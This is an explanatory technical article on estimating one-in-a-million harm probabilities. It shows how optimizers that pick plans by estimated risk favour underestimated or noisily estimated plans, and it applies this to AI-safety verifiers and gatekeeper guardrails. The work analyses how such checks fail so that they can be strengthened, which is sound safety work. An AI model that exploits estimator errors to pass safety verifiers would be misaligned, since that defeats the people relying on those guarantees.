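# Choosing plans by estimated harm probability when the harm is a one-in-a-million event

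## Harm probabilities near one in a million and how they are estimated

In safety engineering, one common way to choose between possible actions is to take the most useful one whose estimated probability of causing harm is at or below a fixed limit. A *plan* is any one of these possible actions, such as a design for a bridge, a driving policy for a car, or a step that an AI system proposes to take. The *optimizer* is the procedure that picks the plan, which can be anything from sorting a list to running a gradient search. A plan's *harm probability* is the probability, under a stated model of the world, that it leads to a specified harmful outcome. The *risk limit* is the largest harm probability an acceptable plan can have.

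In symbols, write U(a) for the usefulness of plan a, p(a) for its true harm probability, p̂(a) for the estimate and r for the risk limit. The rule is then:

maximise U(a) over all plans a with p̂(a) ≤ r

The constraint applies to the estimated probability of harm, because nobody knows the true probability, p(a), for any complicated plan. So a plan can pass either because it is safe or because its estimate is too low. This hardly matters with a risk limit of one in ten, since 900 simulations are enough to estimate a probability of that size to within about 10%. But estimates of probabilities near one in a million can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and an optimizer that searches many plans tends to choose one whose risk was underestimated (the *optimizer's curse*).

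### Where the rule is used

Structural engineers have used versions of the rule for decades, under the name reliability-based design optimization. According to *Surrogate-assisted reliability-based design optimization* (2019), early formulations minimised construction cost plus the expected cost of failure, but it was difficult to put a price on a collapse. Another formulation avoids this problem by looking for the cheapest design that keeps the probability of each identified failure mode under a threshold. *Target Reliability*, part of the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), bases target yearly failure rates on how bad a failure would be and how much it costs to prevent. A failure probability of one in a million is not unusual in this field, since *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) gives the range in the reliability literature as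 one in a hundred to one in a billion.

Operations researchers call the same rule a chance constraint. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, list self-driving vehicles and financial portfolios among its applications. They add that a cautious enough decision can almost always avoid the catastrophe but would be impractical. If more useful plans are less safe, the most useful acceptable plan will usually be close to the limit, where a modest error in the estimate decides whether it passes.

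For automated vehicles, the harm is typically a collision, and its probability is estimated in a simulator. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) describe the method in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. At each step, the simulated system observes its surroundings and acts, while random disturbances affect its sensors, its actions and its environment. The probability of each disturbance comes from real-world data or expert knowledge. The probability of a collision is hard to estimate because collisions are rare, a single trip involves many random numbers, and very different sequences of events can end in a crash. Engineers can also search directly for one crash, which is called falsification, but this tends to find the most likely or worst failure and doesn't estimate the overall probability of failure.

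The most ambitious use of the rule is a proposal from AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that AI systems should have quantitative safety guarantees built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to check the system or its output against the specification. They grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound, which the true failure probability cannot exceed if the world model is right. A level 6 verifier gives an estimate that would converge if sampling went on forever, but no limit on its error when sampling stops. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that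 strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, but their definition also admits these asymptotic estimates, which can lead an optimizer to choose a plan because its harm probability was underestimated by chance.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works on the theory of one such verifier, a guardrail that would reject an AI system's action at run time if the action's probability of harm might be too high. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded work on the wider idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) wanted a "gatekeeper" AI to prove an upper bound on the probability of seriously unsafe consequences, and widened the programme to include estimates with only asymptotic guarantees, provided they involved adversarial training. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose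 models were improving so fast that a specialised AI effort had lost most of its value. In May 2026 his successor, Ammann, judged in a new version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme to verification tools, starting with cybersecurity. The programme still aims to express upper bounds on harm probability as specifications.

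### Why plain simulation fails

The obvious way to estimate a harm probability, called plain Monte Carlo, is to simulate the plan n times, drawing the random circumstances from the world model, and take the fraction of runs that end in harm. It is unbiased, meaning the estimate equals the true value on average over many repetitions. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, point out that its accuracy does not depend on the number of random inputs or on how irregular the set of harmful circumstances is. For that reason, engineers often use it to check more sophisticated methods.

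The trouble is the cost. A single run ends in harm with probability p, so its outcome (1 for harm, 0 otherwise) has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. The *relative error* of an estimate is its standard deviation divided by the true value, here

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The product np is the number of harms one expects to see. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 expected harms, and at p = 1 in a million that means 100 million runs. If a run takes one second, this is more than three years of computing for a single plan. (Lam and Meesena use "relative error" for the spread of one run, √((1 − p)/p), which is about 1,000 at one in a million; dividing by √n gives the figure above.)

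When the true harm probability is one in a million, an estimate from a million runs has a relative error of 100%. The probability that the runs contain no harm, making the estimate zero, is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 0.37. A plan whose true harm probability is three in a million passes a risk limit of one in a million if the million runs contain at most one harm, which happens about one time in five.

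The same arithmetic applies on real roads. A million miles without a test driver intervening is weak evidence that an automated vehicle fails less than once per million miles, although Dalrymple and colleagues remark that its failure rate is probably below that level. A vehicle that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of such a record, and at 95% confidence the record rules out only rates above three per million miles.

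### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws the circumstances from a different distribution, one that makes harm common, and then corrects for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability density of circumstances x under the world model, and g(x) their density under the replacement distribution, the *proposal*. Each sample gets a *weight* w(x) = f(x)/g(x). The estimate from samples x₁, …, xₙ drawn from g is

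p̂ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

where h(x) is 1 if the plan causes harm in circumstances x and 0 if it does not. The proof that this is unbiased takes one line, because g cancels:

E[h(x) w(x)] = ∫ h(x) (f(x)/g(x)) g(x) dx = ∫ h(x) f(x) dx = p

There is one condition. The proposal must give positive density to every circumstance in which harm can occur.

Suppose, for example, that harm occurs when a standard normal variable exceeds 4.753, which has probability one in a million. If the proposal is a normal distribution of the same width centred on 4.753, about half of the draws land in the harmful range, each with a tiny weight. Importance sampling then needs about 540 draws for a relative error of 10%, while plain Monte Carlo needs 100 million.

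The best possible proposal is the world model's own distribution restricted to harmful circumstances. Beck and Zuev note that every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would be enough to find it. But writing down that distribution requires already knowing p, so practitioners have to approximate the distribution. Delecki and colleagues train neural networks to do this one time step at a time. One of their examples is an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller keeps upright against random pushes. The pole never fell in 200 plain simulations. The trained proposal had learned to push the pole further in whichever direction it was already leaning, and samples from it included falls on both sides.

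The weight of a whole simulated trip is a product of ratios, one for each step. If the two densities differ by just 10% at each of 100 steps, always in the same direction, the weight differs from 1 by a factor of nearly 14,000. Delecki and colleagues say that the estimator's variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of random inputs, though a well-designed proposal can reduce it. When the variance is this high, an unbiased estimator can still be unreliable, because many estimates that are too low and a few that are enormous can average to the correct value.

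### Splitting and extrapolation

*Splitting*, which engineers call subset simulation, avoids the choice of a proposal. It writes the tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If F₁ is a fairly common event, F₂ a rarer event inside it, and so on down to the harm itself, Fₘ, then

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

Zuev gives the example of a run of m heads with a fair coin. The run has probability 1/2^m, but each factor is 1/2, the chance of one more head. For a real plan, a *score function* defines the nested events by measuring how close a simulation came to harm. The score might be how far a building's roof moved in an earthquake, or how narrowly a car missed another vehicle.

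The algorithm starts with, say, 1,000 plain simulations and ranks them by score. The top 100 set the first threshold, so the first factor is 0.1. The algorithm then alters copies of those 100 with a random walk, rejecting any change that would take a copy below the threshold, until there are 1,000 simulations above it. The top tenth of these set the second threshold. The process stops once at least a tenth of the simulations end in harm. Zuev tried this on a simple problem with a known probability of 1 in 10 billion, and 9,100 samples gave an estimate of 1.58 in 10 billion. With the same settings, estimating a probability of one in a million would take about 5,500 samples.

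Errors in the factors compound. Six factors of 0.1, each estimated from 1,000 independent samples, would give a relative error of about 23%. The real error is higher because the copies resemble the simulations they came from, so the samples are not independent. The method also relies on higher scores leading towards harm, so it can miss harms that a low-scoring simulation would have reached. *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016) estimates that methods of this type need 1,000 to 10,000 runs per design, too many to repeat for every candidate in an optimization loop.

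Extrapolation takes even less work. An analyst counts failures milder than the harm, which are common enough to observe, fits a curve to how their frequency falls as severity rises, and extends the curve to the severity of the harm. The estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape in a range where there are no data.

### Errors as factors

An estimate of a very small probability can have a tiny absolute error and still be useless. Zero, for example, differs from one in a million by only 0.000001. Lam and Meesena therefore call an estimate good when it lies within a fixed fraction of the true value, |p̂ − p| ≤ εp, a test that zero fails for any ε below 1. Relative error also matters for a plan's consequences. Suppose a plan has an estimated harm probability of one in 10 million and a true one of one in 100,000. The difference is about 0.00001, but carrying out the plan a million times would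 cause ten harms on average, while the estimate implies 0.1.

Relative error understates large underestimates because it can't exceed 100% for them. An estimate ten times too high has a relative error of 900%, while one ten times too low has an error of only 90%, and an estimate of zero has an error of 100%. A relative error well under 100% rules out large mistakes in both directions, but a large one mostly reflects overestimates. For a rule that lets through plans with low estimates, the factor by which an estimate falls short is more informative.

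### Sampling error and error in the world model

The methods above all deal with *sampling error*, the gap between the estimate and the harm probability that the world model implies. More samples usually shrink this gap, but they can't correct any errors in the world model itself.

A safety margin that is ample for ordinary risks can be far too small for very rare ones. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) demonstrates this with design problems that have analytical solutions, so there is no sampling error. In one, the designer of a part under tension uses a conservative value for the material's strength, derived from test data. This makes the part stronger than it needs to be when the target failure probability is 1 in 100, but when the target is 1 in 10 million, the actual failure probability is orders of magnitude higher than the target.

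Dalrymple and colleagues use a formula to make the same point about AI. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a plan proved safe within the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 0.999. So a plan with no risk in the model could still carry a risk of about one in a thousand in reality, a thousand times a limit of one in a million.

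The calculation can include part of this uncertainty. Beck and Zuev treat unknown parameters of the model as further random inputs, so that p becomes an average over the plausible versions of the model. This average is very sensitive to pessimistic versions. For example, a version with a 1% chance of being right and a harm probability of one in a thousand adds ten in a million to p. Bengio and colleagues go further and look for the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. They prove that, given enough independent observations from a fixed source, the harm probability under this theory is at least as high as the true one. The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates, and it does not establish how much data is enough.

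When an optimizer chooses the plan, sampling error is also easier to detect than model error. A second, independent set of simulations will often reveal that a plan passed because of lucky sampling, but if the model omits the way the plan causes harm, the second set will miss it too.

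## How choosing among many plans lowers the winning estimate

Estimates can be right on average for every plan and still be wrong on average for the plan that an optimizer picks. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and the options whose estimates are too high are more likely to be recommended. A client who always follows the recommendation should expect to get less value, on average, than the analyst estimated, even if the analyst has no tendency to exaggerate.

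Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the client overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the figures for other numbers of options. The average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With a thousand options it is about 3.2.

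When the goal is to minimize, the winning estimate tends to be too low rather than too high. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) describes how the lowest estimated cost is on average below the lowest true cost, and how the chosen solution typically performs worse than its estimate. The same effect applies when plans are chosen by their estimated probability of harm.

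Ben-Haim's short proof carries over to harm with the signs reversed. Let a be the plan with the lowest estimate and b the plan with the lowest true harm probability. Then

p̂(a) − p(a) ≤ p̂(b) − p(a) ≤ p̂(b) − p(b)

The first step holds because no plan has a lower estimate than a, and the second because no plan has a lower true probability than b. Which plan is b does not depend on sampling luck, so b's estimate is unbiased and the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side is the error in the winner's estimate, so that error averages zero or less. This holds even if the errors are not normal, differ in size or depend on one another.

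It also doesn't show that the winner was a bad choice, since the ranking can be sound even when the winner's estimate is badly off. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the mistake is taking the winner's estimate at face value. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in the winner's estimate from regret, which is how much worse the winner truly is than the best option. In the paper's simulations of randomized experiments, simply picking the treatment with the best average gave the least regret whenever the treatments truly differed.

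When plans must meet a risk limit, the size of the estimate matters. If every plan on the list is too dangerous, the right decision is to reject them all, but a single estimate below the limit is enough to get a dangerous plan accepted.

### Errors that multiply

Normal errors are a poor model for tiny probabilities, because they would often produce negative estimates. A better model multiplies the true value by a random factor:

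p̂ = p × exp(sZ − s²/2)

Here Z is a standard normal variable and s sets the size of the error. With s = 1, a change of one standard deviation in Z multiplies or divides the estimate by 2.7. The average of exp(sZ) is exp(s²/2), so subtracting s²/2 in the exponent makes the estimate unbiased. Its relative error is √(exp(s²) − 1), which is 53% for s = 0.5, 131% for s = 1 and 291% for s = 1.5.

Splitting produces errors of roughly this kind. *Moving Particles* (2014) analyses a version that counts how many moves it takes to bring a set of N simulations into the harmful range. In the ideal case, the count follows a Poisson distribution and each move multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, so taking more or fewer moves than expected changes the estimate by a factor. The relative error then matches the formula above with s² = ln(1/p)/N. For a harm probability of 1 in 100,000, s is about 1 with 12 simulations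 and 0.5 with 46. Real runs need more simulations because they are not independent.

Now suppose an optimizer compares n plans with the same p and the same s and picks the one with the lowest estimate. That plan has the lowest Z. If its Z is −z, the estimate is too low by a factor of

exp(sz + s²/2)

For a thousand plans, the median of z is about 3.2. The table gives the median factor by which the lowest estimate falls short.

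| Plans compared | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 40 | 370 |
| 1,000,000 | 13 | 210 | 4,300 |

The first row involves no selection, but the median estimate is still too low because a few large overestimates pull the average up to the true value. This skew also makes the lowest estimate wrong by a larger factor than the highest. With a thousand plans and s = 1, the highest estimate is typically 15 times too high, while the lowest is 40 times too low.

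The accuracy of the estimates matters more than the number of plans. Going from a thousand plans to a million only raises z from 3.2 to 4.8, and a million plans with s = 0.5 lead to a smaller error than a thousand with s = 1.

### A thousand plans that should all fail

Suppose each of a thousand plans has a true harm probability of 1 in 100,000 and the risk limit is 1 in a million. Every plan is ten times over the limit. With s = 1, a plan passes if its estimate is at least ten times too low, which means

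Z − 0.5 ≤ −ln 10, or Z ≤ −1.80

This has a probability of 3.6%, so about 36 plans pass. The lowest estimate of all is typically about 1 in 4 million.

With s = 0.5, a plan passes only if Z is below −4.36, which happens about 7 times in a million. The chance that any of the thousand plans passes is under 1%. So halving s reduces the number of passing plans from 36 to practically none.

Plain simulation gives a similar picture with a different error distribution. If each plan gets a million runs, the expected number of harms is ten, and a plan passes if it shows one harm or none. For a single plan the probability of this is

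e⁻¹⁰ × (1 + 10) ≈ 0.0005

Across a thousand plans, the chance that at least one passes is 39%, even though the relative error of each estimate is only 32%. Under the multiplicative model with the same relative error, the chance of any plan passing would be below one in a billion. How often selection will find a bad plan therefore depends on both the relative error and the shape of the distribution far below its average.

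The number of runs strongly affects whether unsafe plans pass. With 100,000 runs per plan, each plan is expected to show only one harm, and about 368 of the thousand plans show none and pass. Increasing the runs from one million to two million per plan lowers the chance that any plan passes from 39% to about 1 in 2,200. This takes two billion runs in total, and it is enough only because every plan is ten times over the limit. Plans that are two or three times over need many more runs.

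### The preference for noisy estimates

Estimates on a real list vary in accuracy. Suppose 900 of the thousand plans have s = 0.5 and the other 100 have s = 1.5, while all the true harm probabilities are still 1 in 100,000. A plan with s = 1.5 passes if Z is below −0.79, which has a probability of about 22%. So an average of about 22 plans pass from the 100 with noisy estimates, and an average of 0.006 plans pass from the 900 with accurate ones.

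The noisy plans in this example are no more dangerous than the others, but the optimizer chooses from among them because their estimates vary more. Even if the 900 accurately estimated plans were ten times safer, with true harm probabilities of 1 in a million, one of the 100 noisy plans would still have the lowest estimate more than 90% of the time.

This is a problem for rare harms because the accuracy of an estimate depends on the plan. A proposal distribution that suits a familiar design may hardly ever produce the failures of an unusual one. A search that favours low estimates will then tend to pick the plans with the least accurate estimates.

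titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applies the same reasoning to a ranking of threats to humanity, where the highest estimate wins and so tends to be too high. The post's simulation ranks 100 threats, with errors that have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (s = 4.6 in the notation used here). The median overestimate for the top threat was a factor of about 60,000. titotal calls the inputs highly uncertain, and they rest largely on how much experts disagree, which is an indirect measure of how wrong they are. But the mechanism is the same, and titotal also notes that it favours speculative threats over those with better evidence.

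The errors can be systematic as well as random. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked at 55 management papers that fitted a model to past data, used it to find a better way of making decisions, and reported the improvement. All but two measured the improvement with a fitted model. To test this practice, Bastani et al. simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Training separate models on separate halves of the data does not reliably fix the problem, because both models can have the same systematic errors. An optimizer that uses a fitted approximation of harm or an extrapolated curve can likewise select plans because such errors make their harm look low.

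### Three ways to use the estimates

The damage from these errors depends on the rule for choosing a plan. One rule is to pick the plan with the lowest estimated harm. Another is to pick the most useful plan whose estimated risk is below a limit. A third is to subtract a penalty for estimated harm from each plan's usefulness and pick the plan with the highest score.

Picking the plan with the lowest estimate leads to the largest errors in the winner's estimate, but the chosen plan can still be good. Suppose a hundred safe but less useful plans, each with a true harm probability of 1 in 10 million, join the thousand dangerous ones, and s = 1 for all of them. The winner will almost always be a safe plan, because a dangerous plan would need an extremely large error to beat them all. The winner's estimate will typically be about 19 times too low, but the plan's true harm probability will be well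 within the limit.

With the same list, choosing the most useful plan whose estimate is under the limit almost always selects a dangerous plan, with a true harm probability ten times the limit. Nearly all the safe plans pass, but so do about 36 dangerous ones, and the dangerous plans are more useful. The decision is much worse than under the first rule, even though the winner's estimate is typically 13 times too low rather than 19. The error is smaller because once a plan is under the limit, an even lower estimate gives it no advantage.

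The earlier proof does not cover this rule, because the winner need not have the lowest estimate. A different argument works if the errors are independent and usefulness is known exactly. The rule then amounts to checking the plans from most useful to least and choosing the first one that passes. The estimates of the plans checked before it give no information about the error in its own estimate, so selection only restricts its estimate to values at or under the limit. An estimate's average over the cases where it falls at or under the limit cannot be higher than its overall average, p.

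One remedy is to set a stricter limit for the estimates than for the true probabilities. *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints* (2007) gives conditions under which this yields acceptable plans with high probability. In the example with s = 1, a cut-off of 1 in 8 million would reduce to 5% the chance that any of the thousand dangerous plans passes. Choosing the cut-off in practice requires knowing how large the errors are and correcting for the number of plans.

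The third rule gives each plan the score

U(a) − λp̂(a)

where λ is the weight on harm. If usefulness is known, this score is unbiased for each plan, and the earlier proof applies to it directly: the winning score is on average too high. But an underestimate can raise a plan's score by at most λp, since the estimate cannot go below zero. Suppose λ is a million, so that a harm probability of 1 in a million costs one unit of usefulness. Each dangerous plan then truly costs ten units. If each is worth five units and the alternative is to do nothing, the best-looking one appears to gain 4.75 units and really loses five. If each is worth 20 units, the optimizer is right to pick one by its own standard, and the error changes nothing.

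A penalty and a limit can lead to similar plans. Branda (2012), in *Chance Constrained Problems*, proved that, under certain conditions, a heavy enough penalty produces solutions that also satisfy a probability limit, although his penalty depends on the average size of a violation, not its probability. When the penalty is on estimated harm probabilities, a very heavy one makes usefulness count for little, so the rule comes close to picking the plan with the lowest estimate.

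### Errors that plans share

The figures for the multiplicative model assume that the plans' errors are independent. Smith and Winkler expected errors to be positively correlated in practice, because estimates often share inputs. For example, several plans for developing an oil field may all rely on one estimate of how much oil there is.

Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is too high on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the bias disappears. Negative correlation makes the bias larger. If one estimate is always too high when the other is too low, the higher estimate is always too high.

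If an engineer tests every plan against the same random circumstances, the harm estimates can share errors, especially when the plans fail in the same circumstances. If s = 1 and three quarters of the variance of sZ is common to all thousand plans, the lowest estimate is typically 8 times too low instead of 40 times.

A risk limit benefits less from shared errors. Each plan still has a 3.6% chance of passing, so an average of 36 still pass, but they tend to pass together. When three quarters of the variance is shared, the chance that at least one plan passes is about 40%, whereas with independent errors it is practically certain. If the plans share the whole error, all thousand pass 3.6% of the time and otherwise none do. The ranking is then perfect, so an optimizer can find the safest plan, but the ranking doesn't show whether that plan is safe enough.

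### When the effect is small

Selection biases the winning estimate less when the true values are far apart, because luck then has less influence on which plan wins. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options whose true values were equally spaced, again with normal errors of standard deviation one. According to their corrected figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the average overestimate is 0.85 when the values are equal, 0.54 when the gap between neighbouring values is one standard deviation, 0.21 when it is two and 0.07 when it is three. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly as the gap widens than that paper suggested.

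The same happens with multiplicative errors if the optimizer picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Suppose the true harm probabilities of the thousand plans follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 in 100,000 and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. With s = 1, the lowest estimate is typically only 6 times too low, and that plan's true harm probability is about 1 in 85 million.

A wide spread gives much less protection under a risk limit. In this example, about 236 plans pass, and about 94 of them are truly over the limit, typically by a factor of two. If usefulness is unrelated to risk, the winner has a 40% chance of being one of those 94. If the more useful plans are always riskier, the optimizer picks the most dangerous plan that passed, whose true harm probability is typically about 16 times the limit. This is worse than in the original example, where every plan was ten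 times over the limit.

Comparing fewer plans also makes it less likely that one over the limit will pass. With three plans that are each ten times over the limit and s = 1, the chance that any of them passes is about 10%. Accurate estimates keep the error small even when the list is long. With s = 0.1, a relative error of about 10%, the lowest of a thousand estimates is typically too low by a factor of only 1.4. Plain simulation would need about 10 million runs per plan to reach that accuracy at a harm probability of 1 in 100,000, or 10 billion runs for the whole list.

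## Why importance sampling with too few samples usually reports too little

Importance sampling estimates, like the multiplicative ones in the previous section, can be right on average and still too low in most runs. This happens when most of the true harm probability comes from circumstances that the proposal rarely draws and that therefore have very large weights. Most runs draw none of these circumstances and report too little, while a run that draws one can report far too much.

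### The two-region example

Suppose an automated vehicle's plan has a true harm probability of 1 in a million. Its collisions come from two *failure regions*, meaning separate sets of circumstances in which the plan causes harm. In one region the car ahead brakes hard, which contributes 0.2 in a million to the harm probability. In the other a camera fails near a junction, which contributes the remaining 0.8 in a million. The engineer who built the proposal was thinking of hard braking, so half of all draws end in a braking collision and only one in 10,000 ends in a camera collision.

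If weights are constant within each region, a braking collision has a weight of 0.2 in a million divided by 0.5, which is 0.0000004. A camera collision has a weight of 0.8 in a million divided by 0.0001, which is 0.008, or 20,000 times as much.

The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of draws. In a run of 1,000 draws, about 500 braking collisions contribute 0.2 in a million, and each camera collision adds 0.008/1,000, or 8 in a million. The probability of drawing no camera collision is

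0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905

So about 90% of runs contain no camera collisions and give an estimate of 0.2 in a million, a fifth of the true value. Another 9% contain one and give 8.2 in a million, and the remaining 0.5% contain two or more and give at least 16.2 in a million. A run contains 0.1 camera collisions on average, so the average estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 × 8 = 1 in a million, which is the true value.

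Longer runs correct the problem, but slowly. Cutting the chance of a miss to 1% takes ln(0.01)/ln(0.9999), or about 46,000 draws.

| Draws | Runs with no camera collision | Runs reporting less than half the true value | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 253% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 37% | 80% |
| 46,000 | 1% | 6% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 1% | 25% |
| 640,000 | practically none | practically none | 10% |

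This proposal distribution is good by the usual standard, because it reaches a relative error of 10% with 640,000 draws, while plain Monte Carlo needs 100 million. Only short runs are misleading, and lengthening a short run a little makes the wrong answer look more precise. When the run grows from 100 to 1,000 draws, the typical spread around the wrong answer of 0.2 in a million shrinks from 10% to 3%.

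Repeating a short run can also mislead. If the engineer makes ten runs of 1,000 draws, the most likely result is nine estimates near 0.2 in a million and one of 8.2 or more. Treating the high estimate as an outlier or reporting the median, though natural, would discard the only run that found the main danger. The plain average of nine estimates of 0.2 and one of 8.2 is 1.0.

This kind of error lets dangerous plans through even without a long search. With a risk limit of 0.5 in a million, the vehicle's plan has twice the allowed risk but passes in about 90.5% of runs of 1,000 draws. A plan with the same true harm probability, all of it from hard braking, would get an estimate close to 1 in a million and fail.

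### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, worked out how many draws importance sampling needs in general. Their argument is easiest to follow with each weight divided by the true harm probability:

ρ(x) = h(x) w(x) / p

This relative weight averages 1 under the proposal. A relative weight of k or more can therefore occur at most once in k draws on average, since otherwise those draws alone would push the average above 1. So a run of n draws will seldom contain relative weights far above n. If most of the harm probability lies in circumstances with such weights, the run will usually miss most of it. In the two-region example, the relative weight is 0.4 for a braking collision and 8,000 for a camera collision.

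Now let Y be a circumstance drawn from the true distribution given that harm occurs, and let

D = E[ln ρ(Y)]

D is the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of that distribution from the proposal. It is zero for a perfect proposal and grows as the match gets worse. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that about exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient, provided that ln ρ(Y) is usually close to its average. Their theorem gives one bound for large runs and one for small runs, and both hold for any t ≥ 0.

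If n = exp(D + t), then

E|p̂/p − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2√P(ln ρ(Y) > D + t/2)

If n = exp(D − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(p̂/p ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P(ln ρ(Y) ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ)

The large-run bound limits the average relative error. A run that is much too short will probably give too low an estimate, because the small-run bound limits the chance that the estimate comes near the true value.

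To prove the small-run bound, let a = exp(D − t/2). The estimate can reach (1 − δ)p only if some draw has a relative weight above a, or if the draws with smaller weights are enough by themselves. The first case has a probability of at most n/a = exp(−t/2). In the second, the contribution of the smaller weights to p̂/p has mean P(ρ(Y) ≤ a), and a nonnegative quantity reaches 1 − δ with a probability of at most its mean divided by 1 − δ. Adding the two probabilities gives the bound. For the large-run bound, Chatterjee and Diaconis set aside weights above exp(D + t/2), which matter little if they carry little of the harm probability, and then bound the variance of what remains.

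They illustrate the result with coin tosses. The proposal tosses a fair coin 100 times, the true distribution has a 70% chance of heads on each toss, and the quantity to estimate is the total probability of all outcomes, which is 1. Here

D = 100 × (0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5)) ≈ 8.2

and exp(D) is about 3,700. The binomial distribution shows what happens at different sample sizes. With 1,000 draws, 65% of runs contain no result above 66 heads, and results up to 66 heads carry only 22% of the total. With 3,700 draws, 71% of runs contain nothing above 68 heads, and results up to there carry 37%. A million draws usually reach 73 heads, and results up to there carry 78%. So exp(D) is roughly where the estimates start to become useful, and accuracy takes many more draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis themselves say that they made no attempt to find the best possible error bounds.

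People usually choose the sample size from the variance, which in this example gives exp(14.8), or about 2.8 million draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that such figures are often much larger than good performance requires, because weights too rare to affect a typical run can still dominate the variance. But for problems with a single most likely way for harm to occur, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond exponential tilting* that both methods gave the same growth in sample size as the harm became rarer.

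The condition on ln ρ(Y) matters in practice. In the two-region example,

D = 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.8 ln 8,000 ≈ 7.0

and exp(D) is about 1,100, although a run of 1,100 draws still has a 90% chance of missing every camera collision. The reason is that ln ρ(Y) takes only two values, −0.9 and 9.0, and neither is close to 7.0. The large-run bound becomes informative at about 58,000 draws, where it guarantees an average relative error of at most 37%. That agrees well with the direct calculation, in which 46,000 draws reduce the chance of a miss to 1%.

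### Proposals that push too little or too far

Too few draws can also cause an underestimate when there is only one failure region. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) examines what the estimate converges to while the run is still too short. The results come from Choi's 2014 dissertation, which developed the exponential sample-size approach independently of Chatterjee and Diaconis.

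In their setting, harm depends on the average of k independent inputs, and the number of draws grows as exp(rk) for some fixed r. They prove that the estimate then approaches the probability of a smaller event inside the harm event. This smaller event contains the harmful outcomes that the proposal produces more often than about once in exp(rk) draws. A higher r makes it larger, so the estimate rises as the run gets longer. It reaches the right value once the smaller event includes the most likely way for harm to occur. (The match is on a logarithmic scale, so it fixes the order of magnitude and not the exact number.)

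The consequences depend on how far the proposal pushes the inputs towards harm. Suppose there are 100 standard normal inputs, and harm occurs when their average exceeds 0.4753, which happens with probability one in a million. A well-aimed proposal shifts each input's mean from 0 to 0.4753.

If the engineer shifts the means only to 0.1753, each draw has a 0.135% chance of ending in harm. In 87% of runs with 100 draws, no draw ends in harm, so the estimate is zero. In runs where exactly one draw ends in harm, the estimate averages 7.4 in a million.

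If the engineer shifts the means to 0.7753, too far by the same distance, nearly every draw ends in harm. But real harm would mostly occur with an average just above 0.4753, and this proposal rarely produces such averages. In half of the runs with 100 draws, every draw has an average above 0.529. Only 6% of the harm probability lies above that point, and the estimates from these runs average 0.06 in a million, about one-sixteenth of the true value.

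Shifting the sampling distribution too far toward harm is more dangerous than not shifting it far enough. An engineer who sees no harm in 100 draws knows that the estimate of zero is worthless, but 100 harms in 100 draws look like success. Choi and Glynn warn that the sample variance can look acceptable too.

Their experiments fit the theory. With standard normal inputs and a threshold of 0.8, the estimates stabilized at about the predicted number of draws. Before that point, proposals that pushed the inputs too little produced no harms, while those that pushed them too far produced harms early but gave estimates that were too low.

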